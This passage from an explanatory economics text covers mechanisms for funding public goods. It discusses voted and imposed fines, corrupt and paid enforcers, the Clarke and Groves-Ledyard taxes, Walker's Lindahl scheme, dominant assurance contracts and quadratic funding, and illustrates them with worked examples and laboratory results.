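|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | 30% | – | – |
| Fine of 4 | 38% | 64% | 22% |
| Fine of 14 | 93% | 96% | 15% |

The large fine worked whether the experimenters imposed it or the participants voted it in. The small fine had little effect when imposed, and its 8-point advantage over no fine could easily be chance. When participants voted it in, the small fine raised giving to 64%, and groups achieved 62% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 33% when it was imposed.

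To test whether groups that accept a fine simply contain more cooperative people, Tyran and Feld asked every student how much they would give after each possible result of the vote. Students who voted for the small fine gave 62% if it passed and 17% if it failed, while those who voted against it gave 68% and 23%. The result therefore mattered much more than how a student had voted.

The likely reason is that people learn from a vote what to expect from each other. Students expected the other two to give about 25% of their points if neither had voted for the fine, and about 95% if both had. Those who expected more from the others also gave more. This also makes a vote risky, because if the fine is voted down, people learn that others may not cooperate.

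*Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman 2010) uses an experiment designed to separate the effect of voting from differences between the people who choose a policy and those who don't. It finds that a policy raised cooperation more when participants had chosen it democratically. *The Democracy Effect* confirms this result with a different statistical method, but reports no such effect in an experiment where people worked at a task and each person's pay depended only on their own work. If voting works by changing people's beliefs about each other, it should have no effect there, because those beliefs are irrelevant to what each person earns.

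Groups can also design the fine themselves. In *Public Goods and Voting on Formal Sanction Schemes*, Putterman, Tyran and Kamei had eight groups of five students play 24 rounds and vote on the fine every four rounds. The students voted on whether to fine people for keeping points or for giving them, the maximum fine, and the amount given or kept at which the fine would start or stop applying. Each point given returned 0.3, so a fine had to exceed 0.7 for each point kept to be effective. The instructions gave no hint about what to choose.

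In the first vote, 80% of students chose to fine people for keeping points, and in later votes at least 90% did. Seven of the eight groups had found an efficient scheme by the third vote. In the last 12 rounds, members of those seven groups gave all 20 points in 419 of 420 decisions. In eight comparison groups that could not vote, giving started at about 40% and declined.

The eighth group chose fines that were too weak, and after its earnings fell, it voted to fine people for giving. Across all groups, students who scored higher on a short intelligence test or were more inclined to cooperate voted for better schemes, while politically conservative students tended to choose worse ones. In a review of research on voting and institutions, Dal Bó presents an experiment suggesting that support for efficient rules may depend on how well people understand their situation. A few trial rounds before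 a vote may improve that understanding, as the votes in this experiment improved with practice.

Rockenbach and Wolff (2016), in *Designing Institutions for Social Dilemmas*, asked participants to invent rules for a public-goods game on four occasions. Many began with centralised punishment and later dropped it. Many also presented the game through an openly fictional story, which worked surprisingly well, and some hid individual contributions. Nobody appointed a leader or allowed the group to expel members. The study was exploratory and had few independent observations, so it is better evidence of what designers try than of which rules work best.

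### Maximising welfare instead of cooperation

The experiments with peer punishment showed that more cooperation does not always mean more welfare. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out which payment maximises welfare.

People in the model either cooperate or defect. They sometimes copy others who earn more, and are more likely to do so when the difference in earnings is larger. An institution spends θ either to reward each cooperator, who receives aθ, or to fine each defector, who loses âθ. The numbers a and â measure efficiency. If a is 0.8, a fifth of the reward money never reaches the cooperators.

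With rewards, each cooperator adds the net benefit of cooperating (12 tokens in the running example) to the group's total, minus the wasted part of the reward, (1 − a)θ. The main theorem is that the best reward is either zero or close to the amount that makes cooperating exactly as profitable as defecting. It gets closer to that amount as people become more likely to copy those who earn more. The same holds for punishment.

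In a population of 100 people who play the running game in random groups of four, this amount is 12.2 tokens per cooperator if no money is lost. It is slightly more than 12 because a cooperator has one fewer cooperator among possible partners than a defector does. If a is 0.8, the institution has to spend 15.3 tokens per cooperator and wastes 3.1 of them, leaving a net benefit of 8.9. If a is 0.5, it wastes 12.2 tokens per cooperator, which is more than the cooperation is worth, so the best reward is zero.

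Rewards usually produce higher welfare than punishments in this model. A punishment lowers the group's total payoff twice, because the institution spends θ and the defector loses âθ, which nobody receives. Nguyen and colleagues derived the exact condition under which a reward does at least as well as any punishment that changes incentives by the same amount. With 100 people and equally efficient rewards and punishments (a = â), the reward meets this condition when a is at least 0.09. A highly efficient punishment can still do better than an inefficient reward. If a is 0.3, for example, the reward always does at least as well when â is 0.45 but not when it is 0.6. Even then, punishing usually raised welfare only when the benefit of cooperating was extremely large, such as 25 times the cost in the researchers' example.

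Two assumptions tilt this comparison against fines. First, it treats the money from fines as lost, but a real authority can spend that money, so only the cost of enforcement is lost. Second, Nguyen and colleagues add up welfare only while the population contains both cooperators and defectors. This leaves out the period in which fines do best, when everyone cooperates and nobody has to pay. It also explains why welfare peaks at a particular reward and falls beyond it even when a is 1 and rewards waste nothing. Larger rewards end the mixed period sooner, so there is less time over which to add up welfare. For a designer who cares about the lasting result, this isn't a reason to keep rewards small.

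Even without these assumptions, maximising cooperation need not maximise welfare. Once nearly everyone cooperates, a larger reward adds little cooperation, and some of the extra money is lost if a is below 1. If a is above 1, as with a prize that people value more than it costs, welfare can keep rising with spending, and an institution that pays only enough to reach a target level of cooperation then spends too little.

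### Rewarding the people who enforce

An authority can also support people who already enforce cooperation themselves. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, simulated 10,000 players on a grid, each playing a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours. Some always defected and some simply cooperated. Others cooperated and also gave up some of their own payoff, either to punish defectors or to reward people who cooperated with them. The institution could raise or lower the payoffs of any type it chose by 1 point.

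Paying the punishers and rewarders raised cooperation most. Paying plain cooperators, who cooperate but do not punish or reward others, did not raise it above the level without an institution. Plain cooperators are second-order free-riders, and a subsidy helps them replace the enforcers. Fining defectors was the only penalty that reliably worked. Fining punishers almost eliminated cooperation, so an authority that treats all private enforcement as vigilantism may undermine cooperation.

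Peer punishment led to the most cooperation, but peer rewards were better for welfare, because a reward raises the total payoff whenever it is worth more to the recipient than it costs the giver.

These results come from weak incentives. Defecting against a cooperator gained 2 points in this game, so an incentive of 1 point could not remove the temptation. When punishing or rewarding cost 0.6 points and changed the other player's payoff by 1 point or less, cooperation died out under every policy. When it changed the payoff by 3 points, the best fines only slowed the decline, and less than a third of the initial cooperation survived. The simulations can help decide whom to support with a small budget, but a fine above the minimum would be a different policy.

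### Enforcers with interests of their own

An inspector who takes bribes may gain more from free-riding than from cooperation. Suppose a player in the running example faces a certain fine of 13 tokens, but the inspector will overlook the offence for a bribe of 11. Free-riding gains the player 12, so it is profitable again. If all four players pay the bribe, each keeps 9 tokens and the inspector collects 44, leaving the players with 36 in total instead of 128. The most profitable bribe is just under 12, because everyone would cooperate if the inspector demanded more than that. Raising the official fine doesn't help, since the players never pay it.

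In 2017 Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues added bribery to a public-goods game in which a leader could punish the other players. The possibility of bribes reduced contributions by about 25%, and giving leaders more power to punish also lowered them. Measures against corruption, such as transparency, worked in some conditions and made things worse in others. A 2023 study by Giuliana Spadaro and colleagues found that corrupt enforcers also undermine people's trust in each other.

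Enforcers can cause harm without taking bribes if they earn money for each punishment. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) ran an experiment with 950 people in which one person received $20 to keep or to split equally with another. In some versions, a third person could then remove $5 or $10 from the first. About 58% shared the money when there was no punisher and 59% when the punisher was unpaid, but only 49% did when they knew that the punisher would get a bonus for punishing.

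A further experiment followed 668 people over 12 rounds and paid some punishers 5 cents for each punishment.

| | Unpaid punishers | Paid punishers |
|---|---|---|
| Punished people who kept everything | 51% | 72% |
| Punished people who shared | 8% | 23% |

Sharing fell sharply when punishers were paid. Paid punishers were 49 percentage points more likely to punish selfish people than fair ones, compared with 43 points for unpaid punishers, so by Becker's reasoning sharing should have become slightly more attractive. The drop came in the first round with paid punishers, before anyone had seen how they behaved. In another experiment, a computer punished every selfish choice and no fair one for eight rounds, yet people who believed the punisher was paid still shared less than those who believed the punisher was unpaid.

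Alam and Rai think that paying punishers makes people doubt their motives, so that people no longer see punishment as a sign that sharing is expected. But the penalties were too small to deter a selfish person, who gained $10 by keeping the money and could lose at most $10. Any sharing therefore depended on goodwill, which payments can weaken in other settings too. Paying enforcers might have a much smaller effect if the fine were large enough to work on its own, as it was for the Swiss students who faced a fine of 14. All the participants were Americans recruited online, although Alam and Rai found the same basic effect in a public-goods game.

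People did not foresee that paying punishers can reduce cooperation. When 399 people in the second player's position could choose their punisher, 42.5% picked a paid one, 24.5% an unpaid one and 33% none. With a paid punisher who could remove $10, they could expect to earn $4.73, almost 20% less than the $5.84 they could expect with no punisher. Voters may therefore support commissions for enforcers even when these reduce cooperation.

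Paying enforcers a fixed fee avoids part of the problem, because they earn nothing extra by fining the innocent. Rules that limit whom the enforcer can punish also help. When Alam and Rai allowed punishers to take money only from people who had kept everything, sharing rose, and it rose most when the punisher was paid.

Someone still has to make sure that enforcers obey these limits. Kamei, Putterman and Tyran study this problem in a two-level experiment in *Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good*. Citizens need an authority that penalises people who do not pay for public goods, but that authority stays accountable only if enough citizens take the trouble to watch it, which is also a social dilemma.

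## Taxes that make honesty about a public good pay

An authority can fine people for giving too little only if it knows how much they should give. For a public good, that amount depends on how much people value the good. Only they know this, and they may gain by misstating it.

Suppose three neighbours, Ana, Ben and Cleo, are deciding how many hours a night to light their street. Each hour costs 12. If the lights are on for x hours, more light is worth 16 − x per hour to Ana, 13 − x to Ben and 4 − x/3 to Cleo. All three enjoy the same light, so their benefits add up. The best amount is 9 hours, where more light is worth 7 per hour to Ana, 4 to Ben and 1 to Cleo, which add up to the cost of 12. This is the Samuelson condition, from Paul Samuelson's 1954 paper. The amount of a public good is efficient when people's marginal benefits, meaning what each would gain from one more unit, add up to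 the marginal cost of that unit.

If each neighbour buys only the light they want to pay for, Ana buys 4 hours and the others buy none. A designer who wants 9 hours could ask all three what light is worth to them. But if a person's tax rises with the benefit they claim, everyone has a reason to understate it. Groves and Ledyard (1977), in *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*, showed that a government that charges people their claimed marginal benefit generally ends up with too little of the public good, although the rule would be efficient if everyone were honest. If the neighbours instead split the bill equally whatever they claim, an hour costs each of them 4. Ana then wants 12 hours and exaggerates her benefit, while Cleo wants none and claims that light is worthless to her.

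### The Clarke tax

In 1971 the economist Edward Clarke proposed a tax that removes the gain from misstating the value of a public good. Suppose the neighbours are also considering a playground that costs 300, with each paying 100. The authority asks each neighbour what it is worth to them and builds it if the values add up to more than 300. If the decision would have been different without one person's report, that person pays a tax equal to the others' net loss from the change.

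| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the playground | 180 | 90 | 60 | 330 |
| Value minus share of the cost | 80 | –10 | –40 | 30 |
| The same sum for the other two | –50 | 40 | 70 | |
| Clarke tax | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Final gain | 30 | –10 | –40 | –20 |

Without Ana, the other two would reject the playground, because together they lose 50 from it. Her report reverses that decision, so she pays a tax of 50. As with Pigou's toll, she pays for the harm her choice does to others. Ben and Cleo pay no tax, because the playground would go ahead even if either one's report were left out.

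Ana pays 150 in all, the part of the cost that Ben and Cleo's reported values do not cover. Her own report determines whether she gets the playground at that price, but not the price itself. If she reports a value below 150, she loses a playground worth 30 more to her than she would have paid.

Cleo would like to stop the playground. To do so alone, she would have to report a value below 30 instead of her true value of 60. Ana and Ben would then lose 70 between them, so she would pay a tax of 70 to avoid a loss of 40. Any other lie would leave the decision and her payment unchanged. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for all three neighbours.

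Two people who lie together can defeat the tax. If Ben and Cleo both report a value of 10, the reported total is only 200 and the authority does not build the playground. Neither pays the tax, because the other's report would have been enough to stop the playground. They don't need a binding agreement, since neither gains by reporting truthfully while the other keeps lying.

The authority also cannot hand the 50 back to the neighbours. If it split the money equally, each would get 16.67, and Cleo would gain from a higher tax on Ana. Cleo could raise that tax by understating her own value. Reporting 31 instead of 60 would increase Ana's tax from 50 to 79 and Cleo's refund to 26.33. If Ben also understated his value, reporting 61, the reported values would total 272 and the playground would not be built. An equal refund works for road tolls because one driver among thousands hardly affects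 the total collected, but each of three neighbours affects it a great deal.

The money therefore has to leave the group, perhaps to a street that has no say in the decision. The playground is worth 30 more than it costs, but the tax takes 50, so the three neighbours together end up 20 worse off than with no playground. Ben and Cleo are each worse off too, and would refuse to take part if they could.

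### What no scheme can do

The economists Leonid Hurwicz, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that no scheme can always choose the efficient amount of a public good, make honesty a dominant strategy and balance its budget.

In general, for honesty to be a dominant strategy, a scheme that always chooses efficiently has to give each person the whole group's gain, minus an amount that depends only on what the others report. Whatever raises the group's gain then also raises the person's own payoff. The Clarke tax subtracts what the others would have gained without that person. Cleo's payoff, for example, is 30 − 70 = −40.

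Suppose that Ana and Ben are the only neighbours, and a project gives each of them a net benefit of either 10 or −10. The project goes ahead only if both benefit, for a total gain of 20. The amount subtracted from Ana's payoff is a₊ if Ben reports 10 and a₋ if he reports −10. The amounts subtracted from Ben's payoff, b₊ and b₋, depend on Ana's report in the same way. For the budget to balance, the two payoffs must add up to the group's gain, so the two amounts subtracted must also add up to it.

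- If both benefit, a₊ + b₊ = 20.
- If neither benefits, a₋ + b₋ = 0.
- If only Ben benefits, a₊ + b₋ = 0.
- If only Ana benefits, a₋ + b₊ = 0.

The first two lines imply that the four amounts add up to 20, and the last two imply that they add up to 0, so no choice of taxes can satisfy all four lines.

The proof covers schemes that must work for every combination of values. A designer who drops one requirement can usually meet the others.

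The Clarke tax gives up budget balance, but the waste matters less in a large group. If a town of 1,000 people gains 5,000 in total from a project and nobody's net benefit exceeds 200, no single report changes the decision and nobody pays any tax. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, proved that the money collected by such taxes shrinks towards zero as the group grows, even if the designer does not know in advance whether the average person wants the project. However, people whose reports almost never matter have little reason to work out what the project is worth to them.

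With fixed cost shares, a simple majority vote rewards honesty and collects exactly what the project costs. But Ben and Cleo would vote down a playground that is worth more than its cost. A vote is harder to manipulate, though. Hellwig cites a result that, under certain conditions, the only schemes that no group can manipulate by lying together are equivalent to a series of yes-or-no votes.

A weaker demand than honesty whatever the others do is that honesty should be a person's best choice if they expect the others to be honest. In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet designed a balanced scheme that meets this demand. It pays each person the average effect of their report on the others, calculated from the probabilities that the others hold various values. The others can fund this payment without distorting their own incentives, because their reports don't affect its size.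 But the designer has to know those probabilities, which Hellwig calls highly implausible. Hellwig also proved that, with more than two people, no scheme that treats everyone alike can be efficient and balanced and still make honesty the best choice if the probabilities change.

Voluntary participation makes the problem harder. If the authority charges each neighbour only the lowest value they could have reported without stopping the playground, Ana pays 150, Ben 60 and Cleo 30. Honesty is still a dominant strategy, and each neighbour gains 30. But together they pay only 240 towards a cost of 300, so somebody outside the group has to provide the other 60.

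### Teams that share what they produce

In 1982 the economist Bengt Holmström found a similar conflict in teams where nobody can observe each member's effort. Suppose the four players in the running example are business partners who can see the size of the pot but not who gave what. They want to divide the pot in a way that leads each of them to give all 20 tokens.

If all four partners give, the pot pays out 128 tokens. If one holds back 20 tokens, it pays out 96. To keep that partner honest, their share of 128 must be at least 20 more than their share of 96. For this to be true of all four partners, their shares of 128 must add up to at least 96 + 80 = 176 tokens, but there are only 128 to share. So under any rule for dividing the pot, at least one partner gains by holding back.

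Holmström solved this by dropping the requirement that the partners always share everything they produce. Suppose each partner receives 32 if the pot reaches the full 128 and nothing otherwise. A partner who holds back ends up with 20, so full effort is a Nash equilibrium. But everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium, because nobody can reach the target alone.

The partners also need an outsider to take the money when they miss the target, since they would otherwise be tempted to forgive a shortfall and divide the 96. Holmström argued that this is one reason for a firm to have an owner who does not do the work. The owner may also be tempted to cheat, because an owner who bribes a partner with 13 tokens to hold back collects 96, and the partner ends up with 33 instead of 32.

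### The Groves-Ledyard tax

Groves and Ledyard gave up dominant strategies and required only that the efficient outcome be a Nash equilibrium. Laffont and Maskin (1982), in *Nash and Dominant Strategy Implementation in Economic Environments*, found that for preferences like those in the examples here, the two approaches can achieve the same set of decisions about the public good but allow different taxes. The difference in taxes makes a balanced budget possible.

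In the Groves-Ledyard scheme, each person i requests an amount m<sub>i</sub> of the public good, which may be negative. The authority provides the sum of the requests, y. With n people and a cost of q per unit, the tax with equal cost shares is

C<sub>i</sub> = qy/n + (γ/2) × [ ((n − 1)/n)(m<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>i</sub>)² − s<sub>i</sub>² ]

Here μ<sub>i</sub> is the average request of the other people, and s<sub>i</sub>² is the sum of their squared distances from that average, divided by n − 2, so the formula needs at least three people. γ sets the strength of the penalty. Each person pays an equal share of the cost, plus a penalty for asking for much more or less than the others, minus a credit that grows as the others disagree among themselves.

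Each person's credit depends only on other people's requests, so nobody can influence their own. Total credits equal total penalties whatever people request, so the taxes cover the cost exactly.

Requesting one more unit costs a person q/n plus a penalty proportional to the gap between their request and the average of the others. In a Nash equilibrium, each person's marginal benefit equals this cost. Positive and negative gaps cancel out across the group, so the marginal benefits add up to q, as the Samuelson condition requires.

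In the lighting example with γ = 1, the equilibrium requests are 6, 3 and 0 hours. The table compares this scheme with one that the economist Mark Walker published in 1981.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of 9 hours of light | 103.5 | 76.5 | 22.5 | 202.5 |
| Groves-Ledyard request | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Groves-Ledyard tax | 40.5 | 27 | 40.5 | 108 |
| Gain | 63 | 49.5 | –18 | 94.5 |
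| Walker request | 4 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Walker tax | 63 | 36 | 9 | 108 |
| Gain | 40.5 | 40.5 | 13.5 | 94.5 |

Both schemes provide 9 hours of light and raise exactly 108, but the Groves-Ledyard tax makes Cleo pay 40.5 for light she values at 22.5. Unequal cost shares could prevent this loss, but to set them the designer would have to know who values light least.

Walker's scheme leaves nobody worse off in equilibrium. Each person pays a price per hour equal to a third of the cost, plus the request of one neighbour, minus the request of the other. Ana pays 4 + 4 − 1 = 7, Ben pays 4 + 4 − 4 = 4 and Cleo pays 4 + 1 − 4 = 1. The prices always add up to the hourly cost of 12. Nobody can change their own price, so each person asks for more light until its marginal benefit falls to that price. Economists call this outcome, in which people pay their own marginal benefit for every unit, a Lindahl equilibrium,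 after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl, who proposed such cost shares in 1919.

But people may never reach Walker's equilibrium. Suppose each neighbour asks for one hour too many. Next time, each asks for two too few, to offset the two extra hours the other two requested between them. After that, each asks for four too many. With five people, each error would be four times as large as the one before. A strong Groves-Ledyard penalty prevents this by charging people heavily for straying from the average.

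### Do people find the equilibrium?

Laboratory tests have mostly confirmed that the strength of the penalty matters. Chen and Plott (1996), in *The Groves-Ledyard mechanism*, had groups of five students at the California Institute of Technology play 25 paid rounds with γ = 1 and 25 with γ = 100, in varying order. Each student knew how much money they would earn from each amount of the public good. Chen and Plott gave each of them some starting money because the tax can leave people worse off than if they had stayed out.

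| | γ = 1 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with the efficient amount | 28% | 47% |
| Students' requests that matched the equilibrium | 38% | 80% |
| Average efficiency | 91.1% | 97.7% |

With the weak penalty, four of the five students earned the most by lowering their own request by 0.4 to 0.8 units whenever the others raised theirs by one. With the strong penalty, all five earned the most by raising it by about 0.2, so their choices moved together instead of overshooting. Average efficiency was high even with the weak penalty because small errors in the amount of a public good reduce a group's payoff only slightly.

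That experiment had only four groups, and each played under both penalties. Chen and Tang (1998), in *Learning and Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Public Goods Provision*, ran seven separate groups under each penalty for 100 rounds and also tested Walker's scheme. The strong penalty did far better than the weak one in efficiency and stability, and the weak one did better than Walker's scheme.

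Later Lindahl schemes were designed to make the equilibrium easier to reach. Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker (2012), in *Out-of-equilibrium performance of three Lindahl mechanisms*, compared Walker's original with schemes by Taesung Kim and Yan Chen. In both newer schemes, people also predict the total amount and pay a penalty if they are wrong, with much larger penalties in Chen's. Nine groups of three played each scheme for 40 rounds, and an efficient choice would have earned a group 243 per round. The table shows averages for the last 20 rounds.

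| Scheme | Gain from the public good | People left worse off | Gap between taxes and cost | Gain minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 63 | 29% | 0 | 63 |
| Kim | 187 | 5% | 48 | 139 |
| Chen | 190 | 40% | 971 | –781 |

Chen's scheme brought people's requests closest to equilibrium, but the taxes it collected differed from the public good's cost by about five times what the good was worth to the group. In equilibrium the gap would be zero. Van Essen and colleagues count the whole gap as a loss, which is too strict for rounds that collected too much money, since an authority could spend the surplus elsewhere. Even so, a designer should worry about how a scheme performs before it reaches equilibrium, especially if people's circumstances change in the meantime.

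### Do people tell the truth?

Under the Clarke tax, honesty is people's best choice from the start, so they don't need to find an equilibrium. Yet many people lie. *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design* (Healy, 2005) reviews earlier tests of the tax for projects that a group either builds or doesn't. In the first well-controlled test, only 10% of reports were honest, and 13 of the 20 participants never told the truth. In a later experiment, giving people a table of their possible payoffs raised honesty to 47%.

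Part of the reason is that most lies don't reduce the liar's earnings. Cleo could claim any value above 30 and get the same result, so experience would not teach her to report 60. Timothy Cason and colleagues tested this explanation with pairs of participants. When people could lie without losing money, both members of a pair were honest about half the time. Honesty rose to 81% when the pair chose how much of the public good to provide, instead of accepting or rejecting a project, and any lie reduced the liar's earnings.

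People may also find it hard to see why honesty is best. Cleo may lose 40 if she tells the truth, but she loses nothing if she understates her value and gets lucky. She has to compare the two choices for each possible set of reports by the others to see that lying never helps. In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li showed that people make fewer mistakes in auctions where they can see the best choice without this kind of reasoning.

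Healy compared five schemes in groups of five students over 50 rounds. A version of the Clarke tax was the most efficient, although only 54% of the reports were fully honest. Most of the false reports were close to ones that would have paid as well as the truth, so they did little harm. Walker's scheme often left people with less than they started with. Healy's choice of values favored the Clarke tax, because honest reports would have wasted less than 1% of the possible gain. With the values in the playground example, the waste is larger than the gain.

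### Why governments rarely use these taxes

Groves and Ledyard did not propose putting their scheme directly into practice. Nearly twenty years later, Chen and Plott wrote that it still existed only in a journal. Governments generally decide on public goods through elections, budgets and cost-benefit estimates, none of which gives people much reason to report accurately what a project is worth to them.

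A council might hesitate to use this tax for the playground, because it would have to make Ben and Cleo pay for something they voted against, charge Ana an extra 50 and send that money to another street. The playground goes ahead only because Ana's 180 outweighs the other two reports, and a wealthy person can more easily put a high price on what they want. Models of the tax generally rest on the assumption that income does not affect how much people would pay for the public good, which avoids this objection. In small groups, the tax is also most likely to waste money, and neighbours can most easily agree to lie together. These problems shrink in a large town, but hardly anyone's report would affect the decision there.

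The same idea works better in auctions. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey described a sealed auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The winner pays what the item was worth to the person who would otherwise have won it, so honest bidding is a dominant strategy. Bidders are free to stay out, and the seller keeps the money, so nobody has to refund it to the people whose bids set the price. Facebook has used a version of this auction to sell advertising.

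## Refunds and matched funding for voluntary contributions

Charities, free software projects and groups of countries usually cannot make people pay, as a town council can when it builds a playground. They can still change the terms on which people give by promising refunds, paying people to pledge, or finding a sponsor who adds to every gift.

### Three cases for a donor

Suppose ten residents want a footbridge that costs $640 and is worth $100 to each of them. The organiser asks everyone for $80, so eight pledges are enough. Under an assurance contract, the organiser promises to collect the pledges only if enough people make them, in this case at least eight. On the crowdfunding website Kickstarter, backers likewise pay nothing unless a project reaches its goal.

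What a resident gains or loses depends on how many of the other nine pledge.

| Other residents who pledge | Give $80, no refund | Pledge $80, with refund | Pledge $80, refund plus $5 bonus | Give nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer (the bridge fails anyway) | –80 | 0 | +5 | 0 |
| 7 (this pledge decides) | +20 | +20 | +20 | 0 |
| 8 or 9 (the bridge succeeds anyway) | +20 | +20 | +20 | +100 |

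The refund changes only the first row. It removes the fear of wasting $80 on a bridge that never gets built, but a resident who expects eight others to pledge still does better by keeping the money. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separates these two problems with the example of a dike that has to be six feet high to stop a flood. Even people who would never free-ride will not work on a dike they expect to end up too low.

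With refunds, eight pledges are a Nash equilibrium, because each of the eight would lose the bridge by dropping out. But any number of pledges from zero to six is also an equilibrium, because one more pledge would not be enough to build the bridge. If the bridge costs $800 and needs all ten pledges, the last row of the table no longer applies and nobody can free-ride. Pledging then never leaves a resident worse off than refusing, but nobody pledging is still an equilibrium. The effort of signing up may be enough to deter residents who expect the campaign to fail.

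### Paying people when the goal fails

Tabarrok's solution is the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays a bonus, $5 in the table, to everyone who pledged if the goal fails. If the bridge needs all ten pledges, pledging now beats refusing in both of the remaining rows, so it is a dominant strategy. Everyone pledges, the bridge goes ahead and the organiser never pays the bonus. Deposit insurance works similarly, because a believable promise to repay savers prevents the bank run that would make repayment necessary.

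If eight pledges are enough, the last row remains and pledging is not dominant. The bonus still rules out the bad equilibria, because whenever six or fewer people have pledged, anyone who hasn't could gain $5 by pledging. The only equilibria in which everyone makes a definite choice have exactly eight pledges. However, each resident would like to be one of the two who don't pay, as in the game of chicken. If three of them don't pledge, the bridge isn't built and the organiser owes $35.

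Pledging is also a dominant strategy if the organiser can keep non-payers off the bridge, however many pledges are required. But turning people away from a bridge that has room for them wastes some of its value.

Requiring everyone to pledge is practical only if the organiser knows that everyone values the bridge at more than $80. One resident who values it at $70 would be right to refuse, and that refusal would stop the bridge for all ten. Tabarrok therefore also considered the case where the organiser does not know people's values. If each person's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the most profitable contract requires pledges from about half the group and succeeds only half the time, even when the good costs nothing to produce.

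Tabarrok wrote that the organiser's expected profit in this example grows in proportion to the number of people. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* finds that it grows only with the square root of that number, which also follows from Tabarrok's own profit formula. If 100 people value the good at 50 in total, the organiser's expected profit is about 2 after paying any bonuses. If 10,000 people value it at 5,000 in total, the expected profit is about 20. The profit depends on the chance that the number of pledges exactly equals the number required, which makes every pledge decisive, and this chance shrinks as the group grows. The contract therefore suits a small group with similar tastes better than a city.

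The result also requires a project that is useless until it is complete, such as a bridge. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, object that it breaks down if the benefit rises smoothly with the money raised. Street lamps, for example, are useful even if only half of them are built, so no single pledge decides whether a street has light.

### Do refunds and bonuses raise more money?

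Laboratory results on thresholds are mixed. In 1991 Mark Bagnoli and Michael McKee gave groups a fixed target and returned all contributions if the group missed it. Everyone knew what the project was worth to each member, and the same people played together for many rounds. Groups of five usually reached the target. Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2009), in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, had people play only once and found that thresholds imposed by the experimenters did nothing at best and often reduced efficiency. This held at several threshold and refund levels. A threshold creates good equilibria but doesn't determine which one people choose, and people who play once cannot learn from earlier rounds.

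In a real appeal for a university research centre, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) varied both the refund and the seed money (the part of the goal the organiser already had). Offering a refund increased gifts by about 20%, while raising the seed money from 10% to 67% of the goal increased them almost sixfold. Donors seem to have cared much more about signs that the campaign would succeed than about getting their money back.

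Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested bonuses on 280 students in groups of ten. Each project needed 300 experimental dollars and was worth between 20 and 100 to each student, for a group total of about 600. Students knew only their own value. They had two minutes to pledge to either of two projects while watching the totals rise. Some projects offered a bonus of 20% of the amount pledged if the project missed its goal. Others paid this bonus only on pledges made in the first minute.

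| | No bonus | Bonus on all pledges | Bonus on early pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall of failed projects | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Average bonus paid per project | – | 21 | 13 |
| Organiser's average surplus if a project costs 273 | 15.4 | 3.1 | 16.4 |
| Organiser's average surplus if a project costs 250 | 25.4 | 17.0 | 31.8 |

Both kinds of bonus raised the success rate by more than chance would explain, but the difference between the two bonuses could easily be due to chance. The early bonus roughly paid for itself. It left the organiser with a larger surplus than no bonus did, but the difference is within the margin of error.

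Paying a bonus on all pledges had the drawback that students waited to pledge. A project is almost sure to be funded once the remaining gap is small enough that one student would profit from closing it alone. When all pledges earned a bonus, half of the projects that reached this point did so only in the last ten seconds. With the early bonus, half had done so within 58 seconds.

Every project in this experiment was worth more than it cost, so the results cannot show whether bonuses would also help bad projects raise money. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024) later argue in *Signaling Quality* that bonuses should work against bad projects, because an organiser with a weak project is more likely to have to pay the bonus and so has more reason not to offer one. Their experiment supports this, but Tabarrok invented the contract and co-wrote both studies, so a field trial by other researchers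 would be stronger evidence.

Crowdfunding data are consistent with campaigns either taking off or stalling. Ethan Mollick's 2014 study of more than 48,500 projects found that failed projects usually missed their goals by a wide margin, while successful ones tended to pass them only narrowly. It also found that founders with ten times as many Facebook friends had about twice the chance of success, which Cason and colleagues cite as evidence that early support helps. But popular founders may also have better projects. Most Kickstarter backers expect to receive the product they pay for, so these data are better evidence of whether strangers can coordinate than of whether they free-ride.

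### Quadratic funding

Refunds and bonuses work best when a project has a known price. A sponsor who wants to support hundreds of small projects, without knowing which of them people value, can match people's gifts instead. Employers often match donations one for one, and New York City has matched small gifts to election candidates six to one, up to $175. These ratios are largely arbitrary. In 2018 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed a formula that is not, now called quadratic funding. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the gifts:

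F = (√c<sub>1</sub> + √c<sub>2</sub> + … + √c<sub>n</sub>)²

The sponsor pays the difference between F and what the donors gave.

| Gifts | Total given | Project receives | Sponsor pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gift of $100 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| 4 gifts of $25 | $100 | $400 | $300 |
| 100 gifts of $1 | $100 | $10,000 | $9,900 |

A lone donor gets no match, because a project that only one person values is not a public good. When a project has many donors, each gift benefits many other people, so free-riding would be worst without the match.

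To see why the formula is efficient, let S be the sum of the square roots, so that F = S². If donor i has given c<sub>i</sub>, one more dollar from them adds S/√c<sub>i</sub> dollars to the project. If another dollar for the project is worth v<sub>i</sub> to that donor, they gain by giving more as long as v<sub>i</sub> × S/√c<sub>i</sub> is above 1. They stop when

v<sub>i</sub> = √c<sub>i</sub> / S

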